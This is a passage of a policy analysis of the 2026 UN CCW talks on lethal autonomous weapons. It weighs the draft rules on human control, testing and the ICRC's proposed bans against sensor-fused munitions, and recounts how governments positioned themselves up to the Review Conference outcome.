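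None of these is a direct objection to the word "meaningful", but all relate to whether a lawful attack can still leave too little control to people. The word raises that question, and several governments would rather not answer it. If control is only a means of complying with existing law, a state that has complied has exercised enough control.

In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepted either phrase and asked instead for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. That seems the right priority, because a strong rule about "judgement" would protect people better than a vague one about "meaningful control", and Article 36 had always meant "meaningful" as a placeholder.

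The strength of the adopted rule depends on what a commander must do to satisfy it. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye understands paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. A commander controls a sensor-fused shell only indirectly, by choosing the place, time and ammunition. The attack on the six tanks would satisfy any reasonable version of the rule. The attack on the four woods might also satisfy it on Türkiye's reading, since a person authorised the shell, the woods and the time. The commander's ignorance of what is in the woods would then matter only under the general law on attacks. Panama complained after the adoption that the report lacked operational guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

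### What the elements would prohibit and require

A July 2026 draft contained more detail on prohibitions and testing than the later text. Governments changed it in the final week. Austria said that a few delegations introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs disappeared. The draft therefore shows what governments were discussing, but they did not necessarily accept all of it.

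The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singles out paragraph 32 of that draft, which would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The paragraph would allow firing BONUS at tanks that a drone crew is watching, but probably not releasing forty warheads over a road in use, because nobody could anticipate which vehicles they would find. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and Türkiye stated on record that it reads this paragraph and several others as restating existing obligations. The prohibition would help mainly by making it harder for a commander to claim that the law is unclear about sensors.

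The CCW GGE on LAWS had also drafted a rule that states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot be used lawfully, except for the minimum needed to train soldiers and develop countermeasures. The rule would hardly affect sensor-fused munitions, because even the crudest heat-seeking version has some lawful use, such as against a tank column in an empty desert.

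The provisions on testing could matter more. The July draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments", and for identification, selection and engagement functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. Meeting that standard would mean flying warheads over buses and tractors as well as tanks. Human Rights Watch had complained in January that an earlier draft had dropped similar wording on predictability, so governments had restored at least some of it by July. In den Bosch described the adopted version as requiring that people can understand a system's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That is useful but weaker, because a heat-only munition that sometimes fires at buses will still do so even if the army using it understands this.

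France told the preparatory meeting that more work is needed on the technical features of tests, legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and the practical side of accountability. The United States also wants more discussion of when a modified weapon needs another review. These reviews matter because a modification can change which objects a weapon fires at, as it did when the makers of the BONUS shell added a laser to the second version. That change was probably for the better, but a software update that widened the range of shapes the shell accepts could just as easily be described as an improvement.

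### The ICRC's stricter proposal

The ICRC wants a binding treaty with two bans. The first would cover systems whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, including some that keep learning after activation. The second would cover systems designed or used to target people. All other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. The table applies the proposal to sensor-fused munitions.

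| ICRC proposal | BONUS fired at tanks under observation | Sensor-fused munitions or uses that would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable systems | Probably passes, since its target profile is simple and fixed | Heat-only types, unless tests show what else they fire at |
| Ban systems that target people | Passes | Any version meant for soldiers on foot |
| Allow only targets that are military by nature | Passes | Types meant to hit trucks as well as armour |
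| Limit duration, area and scale | Passes easily on time and area | The forty-warhead bomb, if the limit on strikes is low |
| Allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Depends on the wood | Any use over busy roads or near villages |
| Require supervision, timely intervention and deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction | Has self-destruction but no means of intervention | All unguided shells of this type, on a strict reading |

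The elements include neither the ban on targeting people nor the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The chair's texts of May and December 2025 contained that limit, and the ICRC argues that removing it significantly weakens the elements as a whole. A state could accept every provision in the current elements and still build a sensor-fused munition designed to attack trucks.

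The ICRC proposes banning weapons aimed at people, partly because it is difficult to recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary, and that armed groups could acquire or modify them. The ban would cover weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. It would not cover an anti-armour shell just because the target tank has a crew, since the ICRC names tanks among the acceptable targets.

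The limit on situations would restrict commanders the most. A wood with six tanks beside it may also contain a forester's hut, which is a civilian object. If "not present" means that nothing civilian may be within reach, the limit would rule out many attacks that are now lawful and would do little harm. It would be more workable if it covered only what the submunitions might hit, such as vehicles that resemble the target or people close to one. Even this narrower version would have ruled out the strike in Yemen in which parachutes drifted towards a fishing village, provided the planners had allowed for the wind.

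Sensor-fused shells destroy themselves if they find no target, so they would meet the supervision requirement if the word "or" allows self-destruction to replace a human supervisor. The ICRC has been reluctant to accept a self-deactivation device as a substitute for the duty to call off an attack, which suggests a stricter reading. On that reading, the shell would need a way to be aborted during its flight of about 50 seconds. Adding one would be expensive and bring a fairly small benefit, because the battery commander can usually wait to fire until the drone crew has had a good look. The same requirement would be far more useful for a loitering munition, whose user may learn of a ceasefire six hours after launch.

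### What governments want next

According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states regarded the chair's draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations by September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. Many were unhappy with the adopted version but wanted to proceed to negotiations. Human Rights Watch similarly argued in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated governments' progress but was enough to begin with.

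Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations and that more discussion would not resolve what the last week had left open. It wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", and feared that without one each country would interpret the law in its own way. Switzerland also wants a legally binding instrument, but would accept a mix of binding rules and political commitments. Panama suggested that if governments merely renewed the old mandate, they should meet for at most five days a year, since they would only be repeating themselves.

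Russia takes almost the opposite position. It holds that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It also believes that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does to civilians. This is a reasonable argument against a complete ban, because a shell that strikes only certain targets in a wood can be safer than a barrage. It is a weak argument against limits on area or time, because weapons under those limits would keep that advantage.

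The United States responded much more favourably to the elements. Its delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement, and the description of an autonomous weapon, which had "long eluded us". But the United States wanted to spell out how existing rules apply before going further, and asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings each year, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily share information about their own practice. Such information from the United States would be valuable because it does not disclose which weapons have passed its own senior review. Jurist reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions at the Review Conference in November.

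Britain, France and Germany took positions in between. Britain stressed the need to keep consensus and asked for a new mandate with broad support, without calling for a treaty. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate, but recognised that others might not and was ready to compromise. Panama mentioned a joint paper in which Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore identified Article 8 of the CCW, on amendments and new protocols, as another possible route. France and Germany also have an industrial interest, because French and German companies make sensor-fused shells. The exclusion for a specific group of targets makes it easier for both countries to support rules without giving up the shells' most defensible use.

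India wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks out of the CCW. South Korea also cautioned against moving them, on the ground that rules need all the major military powers. A smaller group of states could write a stricter treaty without those powers, as happened with cluster munitions. But for South Africa in particular, the CCW's chief merit is that the states with these weapons take part. However, each of those states can block the result.

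### The vote and the Review Conference

In October, seven states from different regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. According to Jurist, they were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, then offered a slower timetable. His draft mandate, circulated on 23 October, provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, and a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Schialer was seeking agreement as chair, so the proposal may not be what Peru itself preferred.

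On 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The vote shows broad support for international action, but not necessarily for a treaty. The committee's text from the year before had only called on CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", which a government could support while hoping for a voluntary code. A better measure of support for a treaty is the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the Review Conference. That count may be slightly high, since Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

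The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but the CCW needs consensus. The Review Conference, planned for 16 to 20 November, ran over into Saturday and ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Governments instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The group is due to meet in March, August and September 2027.

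The outcome kept Schialer's two-year timeframe but dropped the commitment to a protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, a deadline that In den Bosch called unrealistic in March, ThePrint reported. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

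Governments have moved from discussing elements to drafting an instrument, and the United States and Russia can take part without conceding that it will bind them. A government that wants no treaty can still refuse one in 2028. Even so, the drafting could settle practical questions, such as whether a commander must have seen a group of tanks to count as having determined the target, and whether testers must try the sensor against civilian vehicles. Armies could adopt the answers in their own manuals before governments decide the instrument's legal status.
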